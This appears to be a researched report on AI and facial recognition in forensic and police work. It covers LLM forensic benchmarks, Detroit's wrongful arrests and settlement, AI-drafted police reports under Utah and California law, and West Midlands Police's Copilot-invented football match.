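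Some newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Reading it can help an examiner find a mistake, but it cannot replace the artifact, because the model generates the reasoning in the same way as the answer. In *Hey GPT-OSS, looks like you got it*, Michelet, Schneider and colleagues (2026) ran 60 tests with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that laboratories can run on their own computers, on tasks that included analyzing a timeline for data theft and reading the commands typed on a suspect's laptop. The visible reasoning helped somewhat at the medium setting, but often not much, and a higher setting did not improve the answers.

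### Tests with stronger models

The three models in the Android study were not among the strongest available in July 2026, and two were small or low-cost. Academic papers often test models weaker than the best available. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a survey of more than 18,000 papers that evaluate AI, found that the gap between the models tested and the best available grew almost threefold from 2023 to 2026. In the papers from early 2026, the most common main models were still GPT-4o and GPT-4. Each model in the Android study also wrote only one report per case, so a second run might have given different counts.

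Newer models make fewer mistakes in security investigations. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 229 questions about 25 incidents, and on 135 alerts that could be real or false alarms. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly outperformed earlier models, especially on the harder tasks, but both still had considerable room for improvement.

The researchers also rewrote questions that gave away part of the answer. For example, they asked whether there was any evidence of scanning and, if so, from where, rather than which address had scanned the network. Examiners would do well to phrase their own prompts this way, since a question that presupposes an attack can lead the model to report one. However, the test scores answers to set questions, so it cannot measure the share of unsupported sentences in a complete report.

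Begimher, Leo and colleagues at Amazon Web Services came closer to judging evidence in *SIR-Bench* (2026). They tested their own incident-response agent on 794 cases, using a language model as a judge that gave credit for an investigation only if it produced concrete forensic evidence. The agent recognized 97.1% of the real attacks but rejected only 73.4% of the false alarms. It also made an average of 5.67 new key findings per case, but a report could contain all of those findings and still make many unsupported claims.

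*OpenSec* (2026) measured whether agents looked at trustworthy evidence before acting, for example before containing a compromised machine. GPT-5.2 did so before 37.5% of its containment actions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before 39.2%. Both identified the real threat when they acted, but GPT-5.2 also took at least one wrong action in 82.5% of its 40 trials. Like the correct guesses in the bank logs, these results show that a model can name the right culprit without doing the work needed to justify that conclusion.

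Researchers could make such results easier to compare by agreeing on a method. Studiawan, Breitinger and Scanlon propose one for AI analysis of forensic timelines in *Towards a standardized methodology and dataset*, modeled on NIST's program for testing forensic tools. A similar standard for complete reports would need a rule for splitting sentences into claims. Otherwise, a model that states one unsupported idea in five short sentences can score worse than one that states it in a single long sentence.

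None of these experiments compares error rates with and without a review rule. Das and colleagues counted mistakes in uncorrected drafts, so their 28% is not the error rate of reports that leave a laboratory. Some evidence for human involvement comes from incident response. *DeepFaith* (2026) cites work by Kramer and colleagues in which fully automatic incident summaries often left out key details and introduced factual errors, while summaries made with human involvement were more reliable. That comparison concerns human involvement in general, not a requirement to trace every claim to an artifact.

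## Facial recognition matches as leads: the record of a police rule

Police departments have applied a lead-only rule to facial recognition for years. The usual American policy lets detectives treat software's match between a photograph and a face in a crime video as a lead, but not as grounds for an arrest. Detroit has had such a rule since 2019. Three people whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after facial recognition searches have sued the city, and their lawsuits made many internal records public. Anyone can use those records to trace how a false match led to someone being jailed, which no test of AI-written reports allows.

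### How a search produces a candidate

*Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023) describes for a court how a facial recognition search works. An examiner submits a probe image, which is a picture of the unknown person. The software finds the face, turns its features into a mathematical description called a template, and compares it with the template of every photograph in a database. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the photographs with the highest scores become the candidates. Some systems leave out photographs below a chosen score, while others return a fixed number of candidates, however low their scores are.

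A high score means that the software measured two photographs as similar. It is not the probability that they show the same person, and each vendor uses its own scale. The top candidate is therefore only the most similar photograph on file by that measure. If the database has no photograph of the culprit, every candidate is wrong. If it does have one, a dark, blurred or angled probe image can still push the right person far down the list or off it.

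Larger databases also contain more lookalikes. Even if the software gave a high score to only one stranger in a million, a search of 49 million photographs would turn up about 49 of them. An examiner has to choose among the candidates by eye, so what detectives call a match is partly a human judgment.

Errors may also be more common for some groups than for others. All three people who sued Detroit are Black. *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union and the University of Michigan filed for a wrongly arrested man, cites NIST tests in which false matches were up to 100 times as common for people from some countries as for others. Rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian faces. The trade site Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports that the most accurate algorithms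 now show very small differences between groups, but most algorithms are still more likely to misidentify people with darker skin.

### Robert Williams and the stolen watches

In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Security cameras filmed him from above, and a baseball cap hid part of his face. Five months later, Detroit police sent three stills to the Michigan State Police, who chose one and searched for a match among about 49 million images, including driver's license and arrest photographs.

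The state's system ran two search engines, each of which always returns either 243 candidates or none. Both returned 243. An expired license photograph of Robert Williams ranked ninth on one list, and the other list didn't include him. His current license photograph was in the same database, but neither engine returned it. A separate FBI search returned no candidates.

A state analyst picked Williams from the candidates. She rated the probe image "poor" and recorded that features including the hairline, ears, eyebrows and jawline were obstructed or not visible. Her supervisor approved the match four minutes after receiving it. According to King, nobody in Detroit's Crime Intelligence Unit then compared the two faces.

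The report that reached Detroit carried a warning in capitals that it was "an investigative lead only" and "not probable cause to arrest". US law requires probable cause, a reasonable basis for suspicion, for an arrest. The report omitted the similarity score and the other candidates, so the detective could not have learned from it that Williams ranked ninth.

That detective, Donald Bussa, twice tried to have store employees look at a set of photographs. When that failed, he turned to a security contractor who had not been in the store and had only watched the video. According to the ACLU complaint, another detective had already told her about the facial recognition match. She compared six photographs with a still from the video and picked Williams, while Bussa stood a few feet away.

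Bussa wrote his warrant request the same day. He reported a facial recognition "hit" and an identification from a line-up, but did not mention that the witness had never seen the thief in person or that the matched license had expired. Nobody in his chain of command was in the office, so a sergeant who worked in timekeeping and had no investigative experience approved the request. A prosecutor authorized it and a magistrate issued the warrant, but neither had the video.

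In January 2020 officers arrested Williams in his driveway, in front of his wife and two small daughters. They held him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the still, he held it beside his face, and they could see that he was not the man in the picture.

Many of these details are a plaintiff's allegations, and the city later settled without admitting liability, but its officials had already conceded a good deal in public. James Craig, the police chief at the time, called the case "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". That is a fair description of the detective's work, but it doesn't explain why the state supervisor, the sergeant, the prosecutor and the magistrate all let the error through. None of them compared the thief with Williams as carefully as Williams himself did, and each approved something the previous person had prepared.

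### Why the line-up was not corroboration

The software had selected Williams because his photograph resembled the man in the video, and the contractor then selected him for the same reason. She repeated the search by hand with the same footage, so her choice added no new information about who took the watches.

Showing a line-up to a real eyewitness is a weaker check on a facial recognition match than it may seem. In *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union*, the ACLU (2024) explains that the line-up contains one person whom an algorithm chose for resemblance and five whom an officer chose, so an innocent lookalike will stand out. The ACLU calls this a "rigged lineup" in its *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024).

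Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose police put the chance that their suspect is guilty at 10% before the line-up, and a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the other five people in the line-up do, she might pick him 10% of the time, and her choice then raises the chance of guilt to 40%. But if software found the suspect by searching for lookalikes, she might pick him 50% of the time even if he is innocent, and her choice then raises the chance only to about 12%.

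Swapping the photograph does not solve the problem. Bussa's line-up used Williams's current license photograph instead of the expired one the software had found, but it still showed the same man, with the same resemblance to the thief.

Independent evidence has to come from something other than the resemblance. Some was available in this case, and it suggested that Williams was not the thief. Bussa suspected the same thief of other thefts, and police had a license plate number from one of them that was not connected to Williams. Williams had also been driving home from work, outside Detroit, when the theft took place, but nobody checked where he had been.

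A forensic examiner can make the same mistake. Suppose a model suggests Jane Morris wrote an extortion note because its phrasing resembles that of her emails. A colleague who reads both and agrees has only repeated the comparison. A record of who was using the computer that produced the note would not depend on the phrasing, and could show that the model was wrong.

### The rule that failed to protect Porcha Woodruff

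Detroit bought facial recognition software in 2017 and used it for almost two years without a written policy. In April 2019 its intelligence unit adopted a procedure that treated every result as only a lead and required a second examiner to review it. Detectives outside the unit did not have to know the procedure, and it did not apply to earlier searches, such as the one that returned Williams as a match.

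A department-wide policy followed in September 2019. It limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions, required two further reviews of each match, and barred arrests based solely on a match. A search for a watch thief would have broken this policy, but officers still arrested Williams almost four months later, while it was in force, because nobody had to recheck existing warrants. In Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), the department says that only general policies guided officers at the time of his arrest, which is hard to reconcile with these dates.

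Craig told the city's police board in 2020 that the September policy would have prevented the arrest if Detroit had adopted it sooner. But the policy was in force in February 2023 and did not stop Detroit police from arresting Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking. The software had matched an image of the suspect to a mugshot of her. Biometric Update's *Black woman matched by facial recognition alleges police misconduct in lawsuit* reports that the mugshot was eight years old, although a recent license photograph was available. Police put the mugshot in a line-up, and the victim picked it.

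According to the ACLU, the officer's warrant request linked Woodruff to the crime only through the match and the line-up. Police had technically not relied solely on the match, since they also had a witness, but the match had determined whom they showed the witness. The 2019 wording could not prevent this because it required something besides the match but did not require it to be independent of the match.

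Detroit changed its procedures after Woodruff sued. Among the changes, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*, two captains would review warrant requests in facial recognition cases, and an officer who did not know which person was the suspect would show the witness one photograph at a time.

### What the 2024 settlement requires

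Williams's lawsuit ended in June 2024. Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000, according to White's *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024). The new rules are attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) and address almost every step that went wrong in his case.

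| Step | Williams's case | Rule under the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Type of crime | Theft of five watches | Only certain violent crimes and first-degree home invasion |
| Probe image | Blurred, with the face partly hidden | The examiner must reject an unsuitable image. |
| Review of the match | A state supervisor approved it in four minutes. | Two examiners and a supervisor must sign. |
| Reason for the line-up | The match | A supervisor must confirm that other reliable evidence links the suspect to the crime. |
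| Witness | A contractor who knew about the match and had seen only the video | Someone who saw the culprit in person and doesn't know that police used facial recognition |
| Warrant request | The match and the line-up | Further independent evidence, with written approval from two senior officers |

The most important change is that the detective now needs further evidence, such as DNA or phone records, beyond a match and a line-up identification. The line-up also must not include an image that came from the search. That ban alone would have done little for Williams, because Bussa had already used a different photograph.

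The report on the match must now show the original probe image and any edits to it, the date of the matching photograph, and the number of other photographs of the same person in the database. In Williams's case, the prosecutor would have learned that a newer license photograph was on file and would have had reason to ask why the software had not found it. Police must include the report with any warrant request for the person it names. If anyone is charged, the prosecutor must receive the report even if the search produced no useful lead.

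One weakness remains in the form. Detectives show how they established probable cause by ticking boxes for fingerprints, DNA, phone records, witness statements or "other", and a tick gives little information, as on the Alabama laboratory's checklist. The two senior officers still have to ask whether a witness knew anything that the match had not already supplied.

The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028. Until then, Detroit may not weaken the protections, and an officer who violates the facial recognition policy can be fired. These are much stronger incentives to comply than a printed warning.

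### What the Washington Post counted

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (January 2025) investigated whether police departments outside Detroit had similar failures. According to Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isnt with the biometrics*, reporters identified 75 departments that used facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. The records from 17 departments lacked enough detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the matches.

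That left 23 departments with usable records. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people after a match without independent evidence connecting those people to the crime. These arrests went against the departments' local standards (Fortune, 2025).

Fifteen out of 23 is 65%, but this is a share of departments, not of arrests. A department that did this once counts the same as one that did it every week. The 23 may not be typical either, since departments chose whether to share their records, and those with poor practices had good reason to refuse. The investigation establishes that departments in many places ignored the lead-only rule, but not how often they did so.

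The reporters also identified eight people whom police had wrongly arrested after a match. In six of these cases, police relied on problematic witness statements, according to Slashdot's summary, *Arrested by AI* (2025). Witnesses had also contributed to the errors in Detroit.

The Post went further in its entry for a journalism prize, referring to "zero scientific testing on the reliability of these tools". Taken literally, that is wrong, because NIST has tested facial recognition algorithms for years. A fairer criticism is that those tests measure only the software and not the full police procedure, in which an examiner uses a poor still image to pick a candidate and a detective decides what to do next.

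### Fewer searches, and an unpublished audit

Detroit has the closest thing to before-and-after data. About 60% of the 115 requests in 2020 produced a possible match. Police made 136 searches in 2021, 100 in 2023 and 28 in 2024. In 2025, the first full year under the settlement, they made nine, and only one produced a lead. The department told the local news outlet BridgeDetroit that the stricter policies led to the decline.

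The timing supports this explanation, though the drop from 2021 to 2023 came before the settlement. Woodruff's lawsuit and the 2023 changes probably also discouraged some requests. Detroit stopped spending money on facial recognition in 2022, but it can still ask the state police to run searches, which it says it counts in its reports.

Fewer searches give police fewer chances to arrest the wrong person, but that doesn't show that each remaining search is safer. BridgeDetroit lists no facial recognition case in Detroit later than Woodruff's, but with so few searches, this is weak evidence of greater safety. Even if one lead in ten ended in a wrongful arrest, a year with a single lead would have a 90% chance of no wrongful arrests.

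A disputed case makes even this small count uncertain. In February 2025 a woman named Crutchfield sued Detroit over her arrest the previous year. Six officers had taken her into custody in front of her children and released her hours later. Her lawyer says that police did no investigation beforehand. Police told Michigan Public (2025) that they had not used facial recognition. If that is true, her case does not belong in the record of the new rule.

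The settlement provided for a much better source of evidence by requiring Detroit to audit every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which an arrest or warrant followed a facial recognition lead. The auditors had to record whether police held a line-up and what independent evidence they had. If police had no independent evidence, the department had to notify the prosecutor. A total from this audit would show how often detectives obeyed the lead-only rule while it was their main safeguard.

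The department confirmed in 2026 that it had completed the audit but did not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary. It also said it had no data on how many searches had led to arrests or convictions. For the years the audit covers, the auditors should have counted at least the arrests.

### The missing denominator

By 2026 the ACLU knew of at least 14 people nationwide whom police had wrongly arrested after relying on a false match. The Post's earlier count was eight, but the counts come from different organizations, so the difference doesn't show that errors have become more common.

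Nobody can calculate an error rate, the share of arrests following a match that were wrongful, because nobody knows how many such arrests there were in total. In 2023, for example, Detroit police made 100 searches and arrested one person who is known to have been innocent. At least 2% of the arrests were wrongful if those searches led to 50, and at least 20% if they led to five.

The count of wrongful arrests is also too low by an unknown amount. The Post had earlier obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal cases in which police used facial recognition, and found that police routinely failed to tell defendants. People who do not know about a search cannot blame it for their arrest, and others may have pleaded guilty to crimes they did not commit. At least 15 states now restrict or regulate police use of the technology. BridgeDetroit notes that New Jersey requires police to notify defendants,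 which should make errors there easier to discover.

The same gap limits the case against the rule. The ACLU of Maryland argues that lead-only warnings do not work without further explanation, because police had received one in most of the known wrongful arrests. This is good evidence that a warning is not enough. It can't show that warnings have no effect, because a count of wrongful arrests leaves out cases where a detective read the warning, checked an alibi and dropped the suspect.

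Police agencies defend facial recognition as a source of leads. Detroit's department says the technology "has its challenges" but is useful for identifying suspects. The Michigan State Police warn that a ban would force examiners to compare images manually, making investigations slow and expensive and putting the public at greater risk. Both arguments are plausible, particularly for a murder with a clear image and no other leads. But agencies that don't track arrests or convictions can't say how many crimes the software helped solve, and the missing data weaken their case and their critics' equally.

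Accuracy figures for the software do not measure the chance that a person arrested after a match is innocent, which also depends on the image, the database, the examiner and, above all, the investigation that follows. PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws* mentions a NIST review, often cited by vendors, in which leading algorithms were more than 99% accurate at matching high-quality head shots. Craig's offhand estimate was that the software would misidentify people 96% of the time if police used it by itself.

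### Two people to confirm a match in Europe

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires a different check. Nobody may act on an identification from a remote biometric identification system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. These systems identify people without their active involvement by comparing them with a database. The rule therefore covers a police search with a still from a security camera, but not a phone that checks its owner's face.

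The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A country could therefore exempt its police, even though their mistakes can put people in jail.

The duty is not yet in force. In 2026, the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to biometric identification.

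In Michigan, a state analyst and her supervisor both accepted the mistaken match to Williams, which suggests that a second reviewer may not catch an error. The European rule is stricter because each person must verify the match separately, so a four-minute approval of a colleague's choice should not be enough. Two careful examiners could still agree on an innocent lookalike, since both would be judging the same resemblance.

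Article 26(10) of the Act covers searches of recorded footage and forbids police to make decisions that have adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the system's output. Detroit's 2019 policy also ruled out arrests based solely on a match, but the officer who sought Woodruff's arrest had both a match and a witness.

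## Police and expert reports drafted with AI

Police use facial recognition when they are looking for a suspect, and drafting software later, when an officer has to write down what happened. Prosecutors and magistrates may decide whether to charge or hold someone based on that report, without watching the video, as they did with Robert Williams. Unlike a forensic examiner, an officer who corrects an AI draft has the advantage of having been at the scene. She is also a witness, and whatever she signs becomes her own account, which a defense lawyer can later use against her.

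### From body camera to narrative

The best-known product is Draft One, made by Axon, a large American supplier of body cameras and Tasers. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the procedure. When an officer stops recording, the camera uploads its audio and Axon's software transcribes it. Five minutes later, the officer can request a draft. She selects one or more recordings, enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether she made an arrest, and chooses a length of up to 800 words. The software suggests details that the transcript may lack, and she can type or dictate them. A language model then turns the transcript and her notes into a first-person narrative.

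The model is a variant of ChatGPT that works only from speech, not video, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2025), a digital-rights group that campaigns against AI-written police reports. If a man silently raises his fist, the gesture will be missing from the draft unless the officer mentions it aloud or adds it afterward. Axon therefore advises officers to narrate what they see and repeat what people tell them. Where the transcript lacks something the narrative needs, the software adds a placeholder marked INSERT.

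Axon tells officers that they are responsible for reviewing the draft and should not assume it is complete or accurate. The software supports this instruction with five checks, but an officer could pass any of them without playing the recording.

| Check | When it applies | How to pass it without the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | Always | Delete them, or fill them in from memory. |
| Acknowledgment | Always, in wording the department can change | Type a name under the statement. |
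| Planted errors | If the department turns them on | Delete the absurd sentences. |
| Minimum edit of 10% to 40% of the words | If the department turns it on, as a requirement or a recommendation | Move or delete some words. |
| Blocked incidents | Felonies and arrests, unless the department allows them | Enter a different incident type, which the audit trail will show. |

The planted errors are deliberately absurd. One of Axon's examples is a spy network made up of highly trained squirrels. Such errors are a useful test of whether an officer reads the draft, but they don't test whether the officer checks it against the recording, because they are obvious without it. In Warren, Michigan, where police tried Draft One for 60 days, the planted sentence gave the suspect an alibi "involving a time loop", according to WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*. Warren officers had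 to write only 10% of each narrative, and the police commissioner agreed that it was fair to say the AI did most of the writing.

Officers who paste the draft into another company's records system can copy up to half of it, 250 characters at a time, before they have to sign the acknowledgment.

### A frog, a threat and an absent officer

In Heber City, Utah, AI software drafted a police report in which an officer turned into a frog. During a traffic stop, a body camera had picked up the soundtrack of *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background. Police caught this error, the most famous of its kind, before they filed the report. In *Conn. officials pause statewide LE usage of AI report-writing software*, Mahony lists it among the failures that skeptics cite.

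The frog came from the camera's audio. The model misinterpreted a genuine recording, so checking that the sentence had a source would not have caught the error. This shows a weakness in a common defense of these products. A Connecticut State Police captain told Mahony that limiting the software to the camera's audio prevents hallucinations, because the software won't fill in gaps.

A plausible error is much more dangerous. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a test of Draft One that Australia's ABC News reported in October 2026. The draft stated that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but on the recording the woman told police there had been no threats. The reviewing officer caught the mistake, but he was testing the software on an old case and was presumably looking for mistakes.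 At the end of a long shift, an officer could easily miss the error, since people with hidden guns often do make threats.

In a September 2024 memo obtained by the technology site GeekWire, the prosecutor's office for King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told local police it would not accept any narrative written with the help of AI. Chief deputy prosecutor Daniel Clark, who wrote the memo, described an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had never been at the scene. The office did not rule out accepting AI-assisted narratives later, and Clark hoped they would become reliable. A spokesman said in FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle Office of Police Accountability recommends SPD develop policy around AI use* that the office did not want a simple, unintended error to spoil good police work.

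Even if the error about the absent officer made no difference to the facts of the case, a defense lawyer could ask the report's author in front of a jury why he signed a report that put a colleague in the wrong place, and what else he had missed. Refusing AI-written reports is a sensible precaution, but it relies on police to say when they have used AI, because a prosecutor can't otherwise identify an AI-written report that looks like any other.

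### The missing drafts

EFF collected police reports, emails, policies, software settings and manuals from agencies that used Draft One, and found that in most cases nobody could tell which parts of a finished report came from the model. The draft disappeared once the officer copied the text into the report and closed the window. A product manager at Axon said at a public discussion that the company did not store the original "by design", because it did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Disclosure here means the duty to hand over material to the defense.

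Some departments couldn't identify all their AI-written reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a sentence naming Draft One at the end of each report, so it could search for those words and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. When police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled with a similar request, Axon supplied the list from its own internal records. Axon also told Frederick about a bug that had let officers get around the safeguards at least three times.

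Axon has since fixed part of this. Its current guide describes a report that lists Draft One's use across a whole department. It also describes a setting, announced for December 2025, that keeps the original draft. The setting is off until the department turns it on. Axon says it added the setting because of new legislation.

### What Utah and California require

The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as SB 180, took effect on 7 May 2025 and requires every police agency in the state to have a policy on generative AI. The policy must list the permitted tools and tasks, explain why reviewing their output is important, and state that violations may lead to discipline. California's SB 524, now *Penal Code section 13663*, has applied since January 2026 and is considerably stricter.

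| Clause | Utah | California | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The report must contain a disclaimer that it includes AI-generated content. | The report must name every AI program used and prominently state that AI wrote it "fully or in part". | Whether the officer declared AI use and, in California, which program |
| Signature | The author certifies having read and reviewed the report for accuracy. | The officer signs that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct. | Who is responsible |
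| First draft | No requirement | The agency keeps it as long as it keeps the official report. | What changed between the model's text and the final report |
| Audit trail | No requirement | The agency records who used the AI and which footage, if any, went into the report. | Which recording to compare with the report |

California also prohibits the vendor from selling or sharing the police data it processes, except for the agency's own purposes or under a court order. The vendor may still use the data to fix faults, reduce bias and improve its system.

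If the false statement about threats had remained in a signed report, a defense lawyer in Utah would learn that AI had written some of the report, but not whether it had written that sentence. In California, she could ask for the first draft and see that the model wrote the sentence and the officer left it unchanged. She could then use the audit trail to identify the recording that contradicts it. She would still have to obtain the draft and the audit trail through the court, since the statute does not itself give anyone access to the drafts. EFF supported the bill because judges, defense lawyers and auditors could use the drafts in this way.

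The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. The police union PORAC told the public radio station KVPR (2025) that the original version would have made agencies keep every draft, interim version and final version. PORAC lobbied against that as a burden on short-staffed departments. According to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025), amendments also narrowed the audit trail and added that a draft is not the officer's statement. That last change is fair, because an officer shouldn't have to answer for a sentence she deleted as soon as she read it. Comparing the first draft with the final report still shows everything the officer changed in the end, which limits the harm from losing the interim versions.

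A larger gap is that Axon does not store the extra details officers can type or dictate before Draft One writes the draft. The audit trail shows only that an officer supplied some. If the first draft contains a claim that is not in the recording, an outsider therefore cannot tell whether it came from the model or the officer. Storing these details would be easy and would close the gap.

The statute also defines AI narrowly, as systems that automatically draft narratives from camera recordings or an officer's dictated report. The law may not cover an officer who types rough notes into a general chatbot and asks it to write them up, although that is the easiest way to get an AI-written report without buying anything.

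Departments can also break the retention rule by accident. One of Axon's settings deletes a draft when the department deletes the footage used to create it, which may happen long before the department discards the report. Axon warns departments not to use the setting if they must keep reports longer than footage. In Axon's records system, redacting a narrative while partly sealing a case deletes the whole original draft unless somebody has saved a copy first.

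### Laws and court decisions in 2026

In July 2026, The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* still named only California and Utah as states with laws on AI-written police reports, though it said there might be others. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have strengthened Utah's law by making each agency publish which safeguards its software offered, such as planted errors and minimum edits, and whether the agency required them, ignored them or let officers turn them off. The state senate passed the bill 28 to 0, but FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) shows that the House killed it on 6 March by striking out its enacting clause. That was a pity, because the same software can be fairly strict or almost unsupervised depending on those settings, and the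 public usually can't find out which.

In 2026, Connecticut's chief state's attorney, Patrick Griffin, imposed a moratorium on AI-drafted criminal reports so that agencies could test the software and write rules. The police chiefs' association supported him. Public defenders had proposed a bill requiring police to keep all drafts and sign every page, but the moratorium came before any such law.

Neither the Utah nor the California law penalizes filing a report without the required disclosure or bars such a report from court. Utah's failed bill would have stated that a violation did not make evidence unusable. The most direct pressure so far has come from one judicial officer in Arizona, which has no disclosure law.

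Late in 2026, Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner in Maricopa County, released a man whom a state trooper had arrested for drunk driving. The trooper disclosed in his statement that he had written it with Truleo, another AI product, and that it was based solely on his own account. According to ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, Fenzel found that he could not weigh the statement because the trooper had not included his original account and nothing showed how much the AI had written. He therefore found no probable cause.

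Soon afterward Fenzel reviewed a Draft One narrative about a woman arrested in Gilbert on 12 November. He rejected the felony charge because the facts in the report did not support it, a reason unrelated to AI. He found probable cause for the lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight, again because he did not know what the AI had contributed. Draft One is off by default for felonies and arrests, so Gilbert had probably changed that setting. The town's police said they knew of no other commissioner in the county who had raised the issue.

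Two days before the Gilbert arrest, the county attorney's office had sent police agencies a longer sample disclosure, warning that it did not know exactly what judges were looking for. An officer who uses the sample states that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for matters such as grammar and organization, and that the officer personally supplied all the facts. That could be true of an officer who had a program tidy up her own text, but it would be hard to say honestly about Draft One, which writes the whole narrative from a transcript. The new wording also does not show what the officer had said before the AI rewrote it, which is what Fenzel wanted to know. California's rule would have given him the first draft, though a saved copy of the officer's notes would have been even better.

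### What a signature leaves open

In each of these systems, an officer signs the final report. The signature identifies the person a lawyer can question, and the officer who signs can't excuse a mistake by blaming the software. Signing also gives officers a good reason to read every sentence, since they may have to defend it.

But none of the required statements mentions the recording. In Axon's default text, the officer confirms that the report matches her recollection. In Utah's, she confirms that she reviewed it for accuracy, and in California's, that the facts are true. She could sign all three in good faith from memory. If she remembers that the woman was frightened, and the draft says that the man had threatened the woman, that may seem right to her. Reading the draft may even persuade her that she remembers the threat.

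Draft One users can sign a report without having access to the recording. Axon lets departments set permission to use Draft One separately from permission to view evidence. Members of a newly created role can't view video or hear audio unless an administrator allows it, but they can still use Draft One from the transcript. They could then check the draft only against the transcript, which is also machine-generated, and if the transcription dropped the word "no", both would be wrong.

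Griffin objects that officers would be "swearing under oath to what a computer believes it heard." He also points out that a report should include what an officer saw, smelled and feared, which no recording contains. The rule that each finding must be traced to an artifact is therefore harder to apply to police reports than to phone data. A quotation should match the recording, but "I saw his hand move toward his belt" may rest only on memory. A better format would give a timestamp for each statement taken from the recording and put the officer's own observations in a separate section that the model doesn't write.

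Existing logs could reveal more about whether an officer reviewed the recording than the signature does. EFF notes that Axon's evidence system records when a user opens a piece of evidence, so a supervisor could check whether the officer opened the recording between generating the draft and signing it. Opening the file doesn't prove that anybody listened to it, but if nobody opened it, the supervisor would have a good reason to send the report back. California doesn't require the audit trail to include these access records.

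Courts have also found problems by reviewing video. Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court* (2026) reports that Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association, told police executives about a federal case over immigration enforcement in Chicago. Judge Sara Ellis doubted the agents' credibility after it emerged that one or more of them had used ChatGPT when writing up a use of force, and she found discrepancies between official accounts and the video. The case set no binding rule on AI-written reports, and an appeals court later vacated her injunction because the dispute had become moot.

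### Measured effects on time and accuracy

Axon sells Draft One mainly as a way to save time. *No Man's Hand* (2024), the first experimental test of that claim, was a preregistered randomized trial in the Manchester, New Hampshire, police department. It covered 85 patrol officers and 755 reports, and found no significant difference in writing time between reports written with and without Draft One. Ian Adams, who led the study, told WXYZ that officers still had to verify the summaries and correct mistakes.

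Manchester stopped using the product in 2024, and so did Anchorage, Alaska, which also saw no time savings, according to Techdirt. The trial covered one department and an early version of the software, so a newer version might do better. Officers may have spent the minutes they saved on careful checking, as the rule requires, but the trial measured only time, so it doesn't show whether they did.

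A later experiment came closer to measuring accuracy. Adams and colleagues had 92 experienced police supervisors rate 80 reports from a randomized trial without knowing which ones involved AI. According to the ACLU, 20 of the reports were drafted with Draft One. The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports significantly lower on accuracy (p = 0.038), but overall quality scores did not differ. They approved about 22% of the reports in each group.

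The accuracy result deserves some caution. The supervisors rated six qualities, and if those were independent, chance alone would produce a result at least this strong for one or more of them about one time in five. The ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed to an experienced reader. Axon compared 80 Draft One narratives with 200 written by officers alone and reports that they performed similarly on completeness, neutrality and objectivity. Neither result can replace a sentence-by-sentence comparison with the recording, like the one Das and colleagues made for phone data. Researchers could make one using California's retained drafts, by counting the errors in each first draft and how many the officer removed.

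### The football match that never took place

West Midlands Police in England made its best-known AI error with Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose assistant. In October 2025, Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which includes the council, the police and other services, decided that Maccabi Tel Aviv's supporters should not attend the team's match against Aston Villa in the city on 6 November. The police had supplied material on the risk of disorder, and it mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

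Someone in the force used Copilot, and the invented match ended up in the police material. Nobody checked it against either club's fixture list, which would have taken a minute or two. The advisory group relied on the police for intelligence and had no obvious reason to check whether the match existed.

When members of Parliament asked about the match, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told them that the force did not use AI and attributed the error to a Google search. In January 2026 he corrected himself in a letter to the Home Affairs Committee and named Copilot as the source. The sentence had reached the advisory group with no indication of its source. A saved prompt or a note beside the sentence would have shown that it came from Copilot.

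Beyond the use of Copilot, a review by the chief inspector of constabulary, Andy Cooke, found confirmation bias in how the force had gathered its evidence, and exaggerated or untrue claims elsewhere in its case. Removing the invented match would not have fixed the assessment. People who already favor a conclusion are less likely to check a detail that supports it, whether it comes from a colleague or a chatbot. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she had lost confidence in Guildford, who retired that month. The government also said it would restore the home secretary's power to dismiss chief constables.

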